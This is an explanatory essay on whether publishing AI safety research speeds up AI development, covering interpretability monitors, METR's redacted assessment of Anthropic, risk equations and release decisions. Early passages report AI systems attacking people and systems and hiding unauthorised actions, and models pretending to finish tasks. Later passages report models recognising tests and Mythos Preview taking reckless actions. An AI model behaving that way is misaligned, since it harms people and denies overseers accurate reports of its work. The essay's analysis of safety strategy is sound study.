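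Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how neural networks work, and now favours research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better, and tools that do this are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its commercial models. They are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

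The team also uses interpretability to debug models after something has gone wrong. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and computer systems, and have tried to cover up actions their instructions did not allow. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking", and its written reasoning may not contain the answer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models write out less of their reasoning, examining their internal activity becomes more valuable for safety.

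The team hopes to predict how a planned change to training will affect a model's alignment. In 2023, Nanda proposed using interpretability to improve RLHF and expected this to advance both alignment and capabilities. A developer that can find the cause of an unwanted behaviour can fix it faster, and some unwanted behaviours, such as pretending to have finished a task, also make a model less useful. Interpretability could therefore plausibly speed up AI without leading to a new architecture. The size of this effect is unknown because the public accounts describe how Anthropic uses the tools for safety, not how much development time they save.

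The move towards practical problems could make published work less useful for designing networks but more useful for running products. Other developers probably learn less about network design from a monitor for a specific kind of misbehaviour than they did from the study of induction heads. But the monitor is closer to what a company needs for a product, and a rival could adopt it quickly.

Some of these tools are still freely available. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version of Anthropic's "Jacobian lens", which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Researchers build the original lens by measuring how small changes in the model's internal activity affect its later output, then averaging the results over many positions in many texts. Some positions contribute mostly noise. The improved version sorts the activity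 into clusters, makes a separate calculation for each one and learns how much weight to give it. In practice, this mostly means discarding the bad clusters. The improved lens found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey released the code, the finished lenses and an online demonstration, so outside researchers can check the lens and use it on models that Anthropic does not control. They can also use it to find where a model's reasoning fails and then train a better model. The lens itself does not raise a model's benchmark scores, so the two measurements would not distinguish between these uses.

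### What Anthropic removed from a safety assessment

A month later, Anthropic decided not to publish another kind of safety work. The independent evaluator METR had spent several months studying how much AI systems were speeding up Anthropic's research. People outside the company have good reason to want this information, but METR could not estimate the speedup without looking closely at how Anthropic builds its models.

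METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR also thought most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. Both judgements are uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, so a year of current progress could equal between 16 months and three years of progress at the earlier rate.

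METR had seen figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and staff interviews. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It told METR that the redactions were aimed at "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

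Anthropic's concern is understandable, because a developer that learnt how a leading rival divides its computing power between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and what it gained from each, could skip some expensive experiments. A safety report can therefore speed up AI even if it contains no new method, is meant only to warn people, and does not raise any model's benchmark score when METR publishes it.

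The redactions also weakened the warning. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop research from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers cannot examine the reasons for the conclusion that matters most for the future. A second opinion would be most useful on evidence like the redacted material, much of which METR said had several plausible interpretations. METR also said that its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put the evidence together.

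Even the data that remained included capability information, the scores of unreleased models, which made METR's case for acceleration easier to believe. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, with the arrival of Claude Mythos, and otherwise steady progress. With unreleased models included, the estimated growth rate of benchmark scores since October 2025 is about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

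Outsiders could still use the public version to question the company's statements. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress. Roughly, the threshold is met when the company observes or expects capabilities to advance twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet this threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had not taken part in the assessment or seen the unredacted report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued from the public version that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. On 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

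Before it published, METR had protected itself against the worst effects of secrecy. It had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also used its access to check one of the company's safety documents. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outside evaluator with private access can therefore publicly correct a company without releasing the data, although everyone else still has to trust the evaluator.

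A committee of the British House of Commons asked to see more, but Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to provide the full report or the missing information. In a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. She said Anthropic withheld the information because it was commercially sensitive and because it could accelerate other developers. The same redaction serves both purposes, so outsiders cannot tell which reason decided a particular case.

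The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day under the same title. Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for keeping the material from the public, but not from a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. If Anthropic agrees, more people will be able to judge the evidence without any rival receiving it, provided nobody leaks it. But the committee's members may lack the expertise to find a mistake in an analysis of training data, and would then need advisers, who would also need access.

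### Why later effects can be larger than measured ones

A paper's later effect depends on who reads it, what they already know and what they combine it with. Nobody could have measured how useful the induction heads paper would be for state space models before Fu and colleagues thought of the test. Measuring no capability gain from a paper is therefore weak evidence that it will have no later effect.

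The record from 2022 and 2023 may also understate how much papers published today could help developers build stronger models. Back then, a person had to read an interpretability paper, notice a possible use and spend weeks on experiments, so many usable ideas probably went nowhere. If METR is right that AI now causes most of the acceleration at Anthropic, developers may soon be able to have AI systems test thousands of published findings with little human effort. But the same systems could also discover more of these ideas themselves, so each paper would make less difference. It is unclear which effect will be larger, and the answer matters more for publishing decisions now than whether H3 lasted.

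Measurements can understate safety gains for the same reason. A lens that only reads out concepts may later become part of a monitor that catches a dangerous model, and no safety benchmark would have measured that benefit. Unmeasured effects therefore don't automatically count against publication, but they make it much harder to show that a paper hardly speeds up AI. This is especially true when the paper explains something general about how models work, because the same explanation can help people monitor a model or build its successor.

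## How much speeding up can a safety gain outweigh?

Publishing a safety result could lower total risk even if it makes powerful AI arrive sooner, as long as the result reduces risk more than the lost time would have. That depends on how much the result speeds up AI and how much safer people would have made AI in that time. Nobody has measured either quantity well, but rough estimates can show which results clearly lower risk and which do so only under disputed assumptions.

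### How much do safety researchers speed up AI?

In an online discussion with Hendrycks, Christiano estimated that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety, without worrying about whether their work also advanced capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He based this on a guess that 10% more people working on capabilities would speed up progress by only about 3%, because researchers crowd into the same problems and progress depends heavily on computing power. He expected safety researchers to add less than that, since they aren't trying to speed up progress.

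The estimate therefore assumes that a safety researcher adds less than a third as much to capability as a capability researcher does, and that safety researchers don't have unusually influential ideas. Another participant objected that some of the most valuable ideas in AI come from people concerned about safety, including Christiano's own work on human feedback. Christiano answered that such people had sped up AI mainly by persuading the field to build larger models sooner, especially when OpenAI trained GPT-3. Because they did this deliberately, he didn't count it as a side effect of safety research.

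With a 1% speedup, a decade of AI progress would take about five weeks less. That is the total for the whole field, but estimates that RLHF brought AI forward by a few days to a few months suggest that one method can account for much of it.

Christiano thought that refusing to do safety work that also advances capabilities would give up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays. He preferred to judge work by its safety progress minus X times its speedup, where X is the amount of safety lost per unit of speedup. Hendrycks favoured minimal capability gains as a practical rule, because researchers work under uncertainty and competitive pressure and can easily convince themselves that a profitable result is also safe. Christiano's formula can still help check how much such caution is worth, but it needs a value for X.

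### A break-even rule

The economist Li Gan has published equations that can supply one. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a single developer moving from an AI that automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this "takeoff period" lasts 18 months. The hazard λ is the chance per month that people irreversibly lose control of AI, given that they haven't lost it already:

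λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *v*] × e^(−*S*).

*F* is the capability of the strongest model, from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end, and *v* is how fast it rises. The state hazard *h*(*F*) is the monthly danger of operating a model at that level. The step hazard *k*(*F*) is the danger from each unit of capability gained, which arises because developers don't yet know how a stronger model will behave. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 units to it halves the hazard, whatever the level. In Gan's main scenario, a month of ordinary safety research adds 0.086 units, which cuts all later hazard by 8.3%.

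Now suppose that a published result adds *a* units of safety knowledge and brings every capability level forward by *m* months, without changing the time between levels. At each level, *h*, *k* and *v* are the same as before. Developers reach the level with *a* more units of knowledge from the result, but with 0.086 × *m* fewer units from ordinary research, because they have had less time for it. The result therefore multiplies the hazard at each level by e^(−(*a* − 0.086*m*)), and the hazard falls only if

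*a* > 0.086 × *m*.

A result that brings AI forward by a week (about 0.23 months) must add about 0.02 units, or cut the hazard by 2%. One that brings AI forward by a month must cut the hazard by 8.3%. This rule is this reference's own calculation and doesn't appear in Gan's papers.

The rule is the same whether AI is very dangerous or only slightly dangerous, because the safety gain and the lost time both multiply the same hazard. The harm from lost time does depend on how dangerous AI is. Without a safety gain to offset it, a lost week would raise a 75% probability of catastrophe to about 75.7%, and a 25% probability to about 25.4%.

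In other words, a result must be worth more than *m* months of everyone's usual progress on safety. In Gan's scenario, half of that progress needs no dedicated computing power and comes, for example, from studying models already in use. If 1,000 equally useful papers produce the other half over a year, each is worth about 4.4 hours of progress. If Christiano is right that together they speed up AI by less than 1%, the average paper brings it forward by about five minutes at most and easily passes. A paper that was just as useful for safety but brought AI forward by a day would fail badly.

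On the same figures, a policy of avoiding all capability gains would save at most 1% of the time available for safety progress. If the policy made dedicated safety research more than 2% less productive, it would lose more safety knowledge than it saved. This supports Christiano's view of a blanket rule, but it does not justify the few results that speed up AI substantially.

### How solid is the 0.086?

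Gan based the figure on a judgement because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project put the probability of catastrophe at 75% if developers go at full speed, and at about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps that risk. Gan represented the second case as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, and assumed that safety research continues during the pause.

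To find the monthly gain, Gan adds up the hazard over time. A cumulative hazard *H* gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*), so 75% corresponds to *H* = 1.386. A year's research at 0.086 units a month adds 1.03 units, which reduces *H* to 0.493. Waiting with the weakest model raises *H* by 0.018 to 0.511, which gives the required 40%. Treating the government's cap as a pause is a modelling choice, and Gan describes the results as a scenario rather than an estimate.

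*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) varies the monthly gain and reports how much the same pause would achieve at each value. The table's last two columns apply the break-even rule to each case.

| Probability of catastrophe after a year's pause | Safety knowledge gained per month | Cut in hazard needed to offset a week | Cut needed to offset three months |
|---|---|---|---|
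| 60% | 0.065 | 1.5% | 18% |
| 40% | 0.086 | 2.0% | 23% |
| 25% | 0.108 | 2.4% | 28% |
| 6% | 0.172 | 3.9% | 40% |

The less someone expects an extra year to help, the more speedup they should accept for the same safety gain. For a week's speedup, the answer stays within a few per cent in every row. To outweigh a speedup of several months, a result would have to be one of the most important in the field.

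### Safety research on stronger models

The rule treats every month of safety research as equally productive, although some problems may be hard to study without stronger models. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but mentions that stronger models could also help by doing alignment research themselves. *The Checklist*, an earlier plan for how Anthropic could succeed at AI safety, also makes safety work depend heavily on access to frontier technology. This dependence is a reason for safety researchers to have access to the strongest current models, but not by itself a reason for those models to arrive sooner.

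If stronger models make safety research more productive, the loss from a speedup depends on which months it removes. A paper that helps developers reach the start of the takeoff period sooner removes time with weak models, when a month may add far less than 0.086 units. The loss per month may be far more than 0.086 units if the paper instead speeds up the last stretch, when models are strong.

In *Risk Ceilings*, Gan compares different dates for a one-year pause for extra safety research. The best time to pause is at the very start if safety research stays equally productive. The same is true if productivity triples by the end of the period, because early knowledge protects against the hazard of every later model. Waiting is clearly better only if productivity triples and half of early knowledge also stops being useful as models change. The best time is then about nine months in, and the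 pause cuts the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points instead of 44.8.

So time with weaker models can still be valuable, but results that stop working on later models should count for less. If a result loses half its value before the most dangerous models arrive, it must start with about 0.04 units to make up for a week lost near the end.

### Time spent in danger

The break-even rule assumes a fixed time between capability levels, but a result that makes research faster throughout would also shorten that time. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) explains why this could help, using Bostrom's distinction between state risk and step risk. State risk, such as the risk of an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as people remain vulnerable. Step risk comes from an event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and doesn't build up while people wait.

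Faster progress means fewer months with each dangerous model, and so less state hazard. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard*, Gan separates this effect from the loss of safety knowledge when a developer arrives a month sooner by doing more capability research. The lost knowledge adds 0.108 to cumulative hazard, while the shorter exposure removes 0.026. A safety gain of about 0.06 units at the start would offset the net increase, compared with 0.086 under the simple rule. If the takeoff period lasts only nine months, the exposure effect is larger and a gain of about 0.03 units would be enough.

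In the extreme case where every capability level is equally dangerous and gaining capability adds no danger of its own, speeding up reduces risk even without a safety gain, because going slower only prolongs the exposure. Similarly, near the end of Gan's main scenario, an extra month of ordinary safety research does more harm than good, because the current model is already very dangerous and little hazard remains ahead. Both conclusions rely on the assumption that the danger ends when the strongest model arrives. If people then have to live with a dangerous superintelligence, reaching it sooner doesn't end their exposure.

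Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make a more general case for speed. They argue that faster development shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology and makes society richer, and that richer societies will sacrifice more for safety. A later version's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. However, the 2024 argument concerns acceleration across all sectors, which speeds up vaccines and safety methods along with dangerous technology. A side effect that only makes AI models stronger doesn't bring those protections sooner.

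The later version also describes when speed increases step risk, in a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes. Moving dangerous experiments earlier changes their total risk only if the hazard rises more than in proportion to the speed, *v*. If the monthly hazard is *c* × *v*, crossing one level takes 1/*v* months and the total risk is *c* at any speed. If the monthly hazard is *c* × *v*², the total is *c* × *v*, so doubling the speed doubles the risk. Gan uses the proportional form. If haste makes developers careless, a result that speeds them up needs a larger safety gain to outweigh the added risk than Gan's equations imply.

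Speeding up AI might also protect people from other dangers sooner. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, assumes for illustration that other existential risks add up to 0.1% a year and that safe superintelligence would remove them. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. On his figure, a week's speedup avoids about 0.002 percentage points of other risk. Losing a week of safety research raises the risk from AI by about 2% in relative terms, so the two would balance only if the probability of an AI catastrophe was about 0.1%. Someone who counted only deaths among existing people, using his death rate of 0.75% a year, would put the break-even probability at about 0.7%. These benefits can therefore justify a speedup without a safety gain only for people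 who think AI is fairly safe.

### Progress that builds up during a delay

Avoiding a speedup may not give people more time with the models that matter. While developers wait, computing power keeps growing and unused ideas accumulate. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so a developer that resumes after a year's pause has four times as much. If it devotes the usual share of it to capability research, it will advance from the same level twice as fast as it would have a year earlier. Carlsmith lists such "overhangs" among the ways that restraint could backfire, because society might have to absorb a lot of progress at once.

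In Gan's model, the developer could also avoid a jump after a year's wait by following its original schedule. It would then need only an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and could use the rest for safety, so the computing power built up during the wait would be an advantage. This depends on someone limiting the pace after the wait.

Withholding a single result raises the same problem. Suppose a team discovers a training technique that would bring AI forward by a month but keeps it secret, and another team finds it a year later. Models that appear during that year may arrive up to a month late, but developers could then catch up, so later models would arrive when they would have anyway. If the dangerous models come after that, secrecy has not delayed them and has made progress more sudden. Christiano used a similar argument to defend his work on RLHF.

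The *m* in the break-even rule should therefore be the number of months by which a result brings forward the dangerous levels. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the hazard comes in the last three months of the takeoff period, so a speedup that has disappeared by then adds little risk. The same correction applies to the safety gain, because publishing a protection early adds little in those months if others would have found it by then. The argument also assumes that developers catch up completely, which they may not do if they would have spent the year building further advances on the technique or raising money because of it.

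### Keeping capability within a safe range

In Gan's model, the hazard falls smoothly as safety knowledge grows, so even a small gain helps. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses a simpler model in which the timing of a gain can be decisive. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far. Its safety range extends to the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier within the range.

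For example, suppose a developer's frontier is at 8 and its safety range reaches 10. The frontier advances by 1 a month and the range by 0.8, so the frontier will leave the range in ten months. A result that immediately extends the range by 0.5 would delay this to twelve and a half months. But if the result also raises the frontier's speed to 1.05 a month, the frontier will again leave the range in ten months, and at 1.1 a month, it will leave in just over eight. A one-off safety gain can be outweighed by a small but lasting increase in speed, even when the gain looks much larger at publication. In Gan's terms, *m* keeps growing after the result comes out.

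Carlsmith also credits two abilities that Gan's equation leaves out. Safety progress extends the range, but developers also need to know where its edge is (risk evaluation) and be able to stop before they reach it (capability restraint). He compares AI development to exploring a dark cave with patches of toxic slime. A heat lamp removes the slime, a flashlight reveals it, and the explorers must be willing to stand still until the way is clear. A better test for dangerous behaviour is like the flashlight. It adds nothing directly to *S*, but it could prevent a catastrophe if someone acts on the result. If developers would carry on regardless of the result, even a small speedup for the sake of the test would be hard to justify.

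Carlsmith acknowledges that safety comes in degrees and that capability has many dimensions, so a real developer has no single edge to find. The two models are most useful together, because Gan's suits results that make many kinds of failure a little less likely, while Carlsmith's suits results that developers need before they can safely take a particular step.

Neither model is grounds for assuming that safety research will continue at its usual rate if AI speeds up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race to build AI as capable as people would undermine technical safety research by leaving less time for caution. Under Gan's equations, a developer that cut safety research from 5% of its computing power to 1.25% would gain safety knowledge 25% more slowly. Over an 18-month takeoff period, it would lose the equivalent of four and a half months of safety progress at the original rate.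 A research result that brought AI forward by only a week could therefore do far more harm if it also led developers to make such a cut. The size of this effect depends on how rivals respond, which a model of one developer can't show.

### AI systems that do both kinds of research

Christiano based his estimate on the number of human researchers, a measure that is becoming less useful as AI systems do more of the work. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI systems already cause most of the recent acceleration there. A method for building better automated safety researchers could be the most valuable safety result, but the same systems can usually also do capability research.

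Carlsmith's essay *AI for AI safety* argues for directing frontier AI labour disproportionately towards strengthening safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint. It describes two interacting feedback loops. In one, stronger AI helps people build still stronger AI. In the other, AI helps make stronger systems safe, which people can then use for more safety work. The balance between the loops depends partly on what developers choose to do with their models. Carlsmith adds that even if AI systems do all the alignment work, the amount of time they have still matters.

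Gan's figures illustrate how much this choice could matter. The main scenario assumes that AI makes capability research ten times faster by the end of the takeoff period, while a month of safety research achieves as much at the end as at the start. If a developer nearly doubled its effort on capability research, the period would shrink from 18 months to 14.6 and the probability of catastrophe would rise from 75% to 81%. If safety research instead became 25% more productive and nothing else changed, the probability would fall from 75% to 63%.

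Suppose that AI systems help safety and capability research equally, and that their help is worth a doubling of the computing power for each. Under Gan's equations, the takeoff period shrinks to about 14.4 months and safety knowledge grows 21% faster. Developers reach the strongest model with slightly less safety knowledge than they would have without the help, but they spend less time exposed to dangerous models. The two effects almost cancel, and the probability of catastrophe stays just below 75%. In this scenario, a small tilt towards either kind of research would therefore decide whether automation lowers the risk. The result depends on Gan's assumptions about diminishing returns, which nobody has tested for automated research.

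As with interpretability, it may be hard to tell which kind of research an AI system is doing. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines a regulator who must decide how a developer divides its computing power before knowing how well safety research works or whether it also advances capability. The regulator tries to minimise catastrophe while keeping delay and customers' loss of services within limits.

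Gan considers 13 ways that safety research might work. In the ten where it doesn't advance capability, the best fixed division gives a catastrophe probability within 0.15 percentage points of what an informed regulator could achieve with the main budget. In the three where it does, the gap can reach 5.9 points. Learning whether safety research advances capability would remove the gap, but learning whether it is unusually unproductive would not reduce it.

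The gap doesn't show that the side effect makes AI more dangerous. In Gan's model, safety research that also advances capability causes less delay and less loss to customers, so an informed regulator could have justified more of it. Someone who wants AI to slow down would not count the avoided delay as a benefit. Both that person and the regulator would have reason to measure how much automated safety research adds to capability before deciding how much of it to fund.

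## Can a safety result hasten development or release without adding capability?

A developer sometimes holds back a model it has built because the model fails too often to sell or could do too much damage. A safety method that fixes either problem lets the developer release the model sooner, even if the model's capability scores stay the same. Suppose a company has trained a model to read medical scans. It is accurate enough for hospitals, except that it makes confident mistakes on scans unlike any in its training data. The anomaly detector from the four-step example would send those scans to a doctor. The company could then sell the model, even though it would read scans no better than before.

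Developers use their own models to write code and run experiments, and they hand over more of this work as they come to trust a model. A method that lets them trust it earlier could also speed up work on the next model.

### Does robustness research make systems safer or just earlier?

In *Some AI research areas* (2020), the AI researcher Andrew Critch scored ten research fields by how much they help to prevent existential risk. He gave interpretability 8 out of 10 and gave robustness to unfamiliar situations, which covers the anomaly detector, 1. Critch reasoned that technology companies can't roll out AI products without this kind of robustness, so they have every incentive to pay for it themselves. In the discussion that followed, he added that progress on it mostly makes deployment happen a bit earlier and does little to make the system more reliable at launch.

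Suppose a company will release a model once it fails on no more than 5% of jobs. It now fails on 8%, and ordinary research halves the failure rate every year, so release is about eight months away. A new robustness method then cuts the rate to 6% at once, and release is only about three months away. The model fails on 5% of jobs at release either way, but the new method gets it to customers about five months sooner.

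Christiano objected that companies weigh several qualities at once. Suppose a company will release a model when its scores for reliability and speed add up to 20. Both scores are now 8 and rise by one point a month, so the model comes out in two months, scoring 10 on each. If a robustness method adds two points of reliability now, the model comes out in one month, scoring 11 on reliability and 9 on speed. The method makes the model more reliable at release, as Christiano argued, but it also moves the release a month earlier.

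Critch answered that reliability matters so much in real deployment decisions that it is roughly right to treat it as the only factor. This is plausible for a self-driving car, but less so for a chatbot, since OpenAI offered InstructGPT to customers even though it still made things up. Critch also said he thought robustness research did little for humanity's long-term survival, but he wasn't asking people to fear it for hastening AI.

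Critch and David Krueger, another AI researcher, had given a similar warning in a long report published that year. According to *Summary of AI Research Considerations*, they repeatedly ask researchers to consider whether their work could do harm, because solving the problem of aligning one system with one person could speed up the deployment of powerful AI.

Critch has since claimed much more broadly that any technical field, including AI safety and alignment, can be unsafe depending on how people use it. An obedient model will help someone who wants to build a dangerous one, and a truthful model will answer that person's questions correctly. He thinks alignment advances almost always bring powerful AI closer, because companies immediately use them to make their products and internal tools do what they want. He doesn't think this is always bad. He was glad that OpenAI released GPT-4 to the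 public quickly, because it helped people understand what AI could do.

One reader suggested that aligning AI with human flourishing would be safer than aligning it only with its user's wishes. Critch replied that nobody can check whether even this work will help without a model of how companies, governments and individuals will use the results. "Almost always" is a strong claim, and he supports it with examples of how companies use alignment methods, not with a count of methods and their effects. But the claim that effects depend on how people use the results can be made without such a count, and it is enough to undermine the speed step as a general rule.

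### A firm that bears only part of the harm

In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger describes a "ditch of danger" between badly aligned systems and trustworthy ones. Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful and the incentive to deploy it becomes huge, although its developers still don't know how it works or whether they can trust it. Krueger attributes this to existential risk being an externality, a harm that falls mostly on people other than those who decide. His example is a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Among eight billion people, that is 8,000 expected deaths. If developers released a million such systems with independent risks, the chance of extinction would be about 63%.

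A less extreme example shows how a safety improvement can make things worse. Suppose releasing a model would earn a firm $2 billion, and a catastrophe would cost the firm $40 billion, everything it owns. The firm profits on average if the probability of a catastrophe is below 2/40, or 5%. Society as a whole, including the firm, would gain $10 billion from the release but lose $2 trillion in a catastrophe, so it benefits on average only if the probability is below 10/2,000, or 0.5%.

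| Probability of catastrophe | Firm's expected gain from release | Does the firm release? | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | −$1.2 billion | No | 0 |
| 4% | $0.4 billion | Yes | −$70 billion |
| 1% | $1.6 billion | Yes | −$10 billion |
| 0.2% | $1.9 billion | Yes | $6 billion |

A safety method that cuts the probability from 8% to 4% makes the model half as dangerous but leaves society $70 billion worse off, because the firm releases a model it would otherwise have kept to itself. A second method that cuts the probability from 4% to 1% leaves society $60 billion better off, since the firm was going to release the model anyway. Only the first method does harm, because it brings the risk below the firm's own threshold for release, and no capability benchmark could detect that difference.

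The result also depends on who sets the threshold. If a regulator barred releases above 0.5%, the first method would do no harm and would bring the model closer to a release worth having. Making the firm pay for the damage afterwards would achieve less, because a firm that owns $40 billion can't pay $2 trillion.

The table assumes that the firm would never have released the model without the first method. But suppose the firm's earnings from the model would have risen to $4 billion within a year. Its threshold would then be 10%, so it would release the model with the full 8% risk. Society would gain the extra $2 billion but lose $148 billion overall. The method that allowed an early release at 4% risk would then have roughly halved the damage. Whether a safety result does good or harm can therefore depend on how long the developer would have waited without it, which is usually the hardest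 thing to find out.

### Partial progress and abrupt failure

The firm in the table knows the risk and takes it because others would bear most of the harm. An argument that circulated on AI safety forums around the start of 2022 also covers firms that misjudge the risk. A robot that cleans houses but occasionally kills a baby would not be profitable. If safety researchers fix the fault, the robots sell, and the company gains the money and confidence to build something more powerful.

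Whether the confidence is justified depends on how AI systems fail. If they fail gradually, faults in a powerful model resemble those in weaker models, so developers learn something useful by fixing the weaker models. If they fail abruptly, models seem safe until they gain some particular ability, such as recognising that they are in training, and then become dangerous. The company would then learn nothing about the next model from a long record of safe cleaning robots, though it would probably take that record as good evidence.

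If failure is abrupt, partial progress on safety can be worse than either no progress or complete success. With no safety research, even the weak robots would be unsellable, and the company might never get as far as the dangerous model. With complete success, the dangerous model would be safe. With partial progress, the company can keep selling robots up to the point of catastrophe. This argument applies even to a firm that would bear all the harm itself, because the firm misjudges the size of the risk. The threshold example instead requires a firm that can push most of the harm on to others, and it works without abrupt failure.

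The argument is better used to choose between kinds of research. It can't be a reason to prefer research that solves everything at once, because nobody can reach complete success without passing through partial success. A company will pay to stop its chatbot from making racist remarks, so outsiders who do this work mostly free up the company's money for other things, including capability research. Companies have much less reason to pay for theory that matters only for very powerful systems, so outside work there adds more. But theory could also be the worst choice, if it supplied the missing step that made a nearly safe and very powerful model profitable. The argument's conclusion was that safety research should continue in the meantime, because a research programme is easier to stop than to start.

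Current evidence on abrupt failure is mixed. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes it more plausible that one could behave well throughout testing and badly afterwards. But Anthropic saw early versions of its model Claude Mythos Preview take reckless actions on rare occasions while staff were using them, so there was warning of at least some faults.

Mythos Preview is also an example of how trust can offset better alignment. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judged it the best-aligned model it had trained by essentially every available measure, but considered its misalignment risk, though very low, higher than that of earlier models. A separate Anthropic risk report noted that the model was more capable than any before it and that people were using it with more autonomy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells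 Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the company's analogy of a seasoned mountain guide, who may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice. Skill accounts for much of the added danger, so the case doesn't show how much came from people trusting the model because it was better aligned.

### From Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but decided not to offer it to the public, mainly because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. About 50 organisations got access for defensive work. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said it eventually wanted all its users to have models of this class, but first needed safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed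 such safeguards.

A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, explaining in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that its safeguards were now "robust enough for a general release". The main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model answers instead, which happens in less than 5% of sessions. In the rest, Fable 5 performs as well as Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, which only selected partners may use.

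The classifiers don't make the model more capable, and they make it less capable on the requests they block. Yet Anthropic says they made the release possible. It wrote that it set them to block many harmless requests so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly". According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before the launch. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the company had gone from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version in under three months; the actual gap was nine weeks.

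It is uncertain what Anthropic would have done without the classifiers. If it had kept to its stated condition, the public would have waited longer, perhaps much longer. But its formal safety policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview, so it could have changed its mind, and might have done so because the model was so valuable. Money and computing power may also have affected the date. Mythos Preview cost partners $25 per million input tokens, while Fable 5 costs $10, and even at Fable 5's release Anthropic worried about having enough capacity to meet demand. For these reasons, part of the nine-week wait for a general release might have happened anyway.

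*What just happened?*, an essay by a former OpenAI researcher, gives a reason to distrust anyone's answer to such questions, including the companies'. Researchers under commercial pressure can always find a version of events in which their work helped, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The essay's main example is OpenAI's path to ChatGPT, a commercial success that its author counts among the events that have most accelerated AI. Anthropic's statements from April and June are better evidence than most, because the company stated its condition before meeting it.

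The release gave the public a model of this strength sooner but did not speed up its development, because Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February. Any effect on the next generation of models would have to come through extra revenue or through customers who used Fable 5 for their own AI research. The payments company Stripe reported that in early testing, the model took a day to make a change to Stripe's code that would have taken a team more than two months. AI developers could save time in the same way, and the classifiers do not target ordinary programming.

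### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI's case concerns training rather than release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's safety policy calls critical. During the pause, OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research computers and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment from smaller runs.

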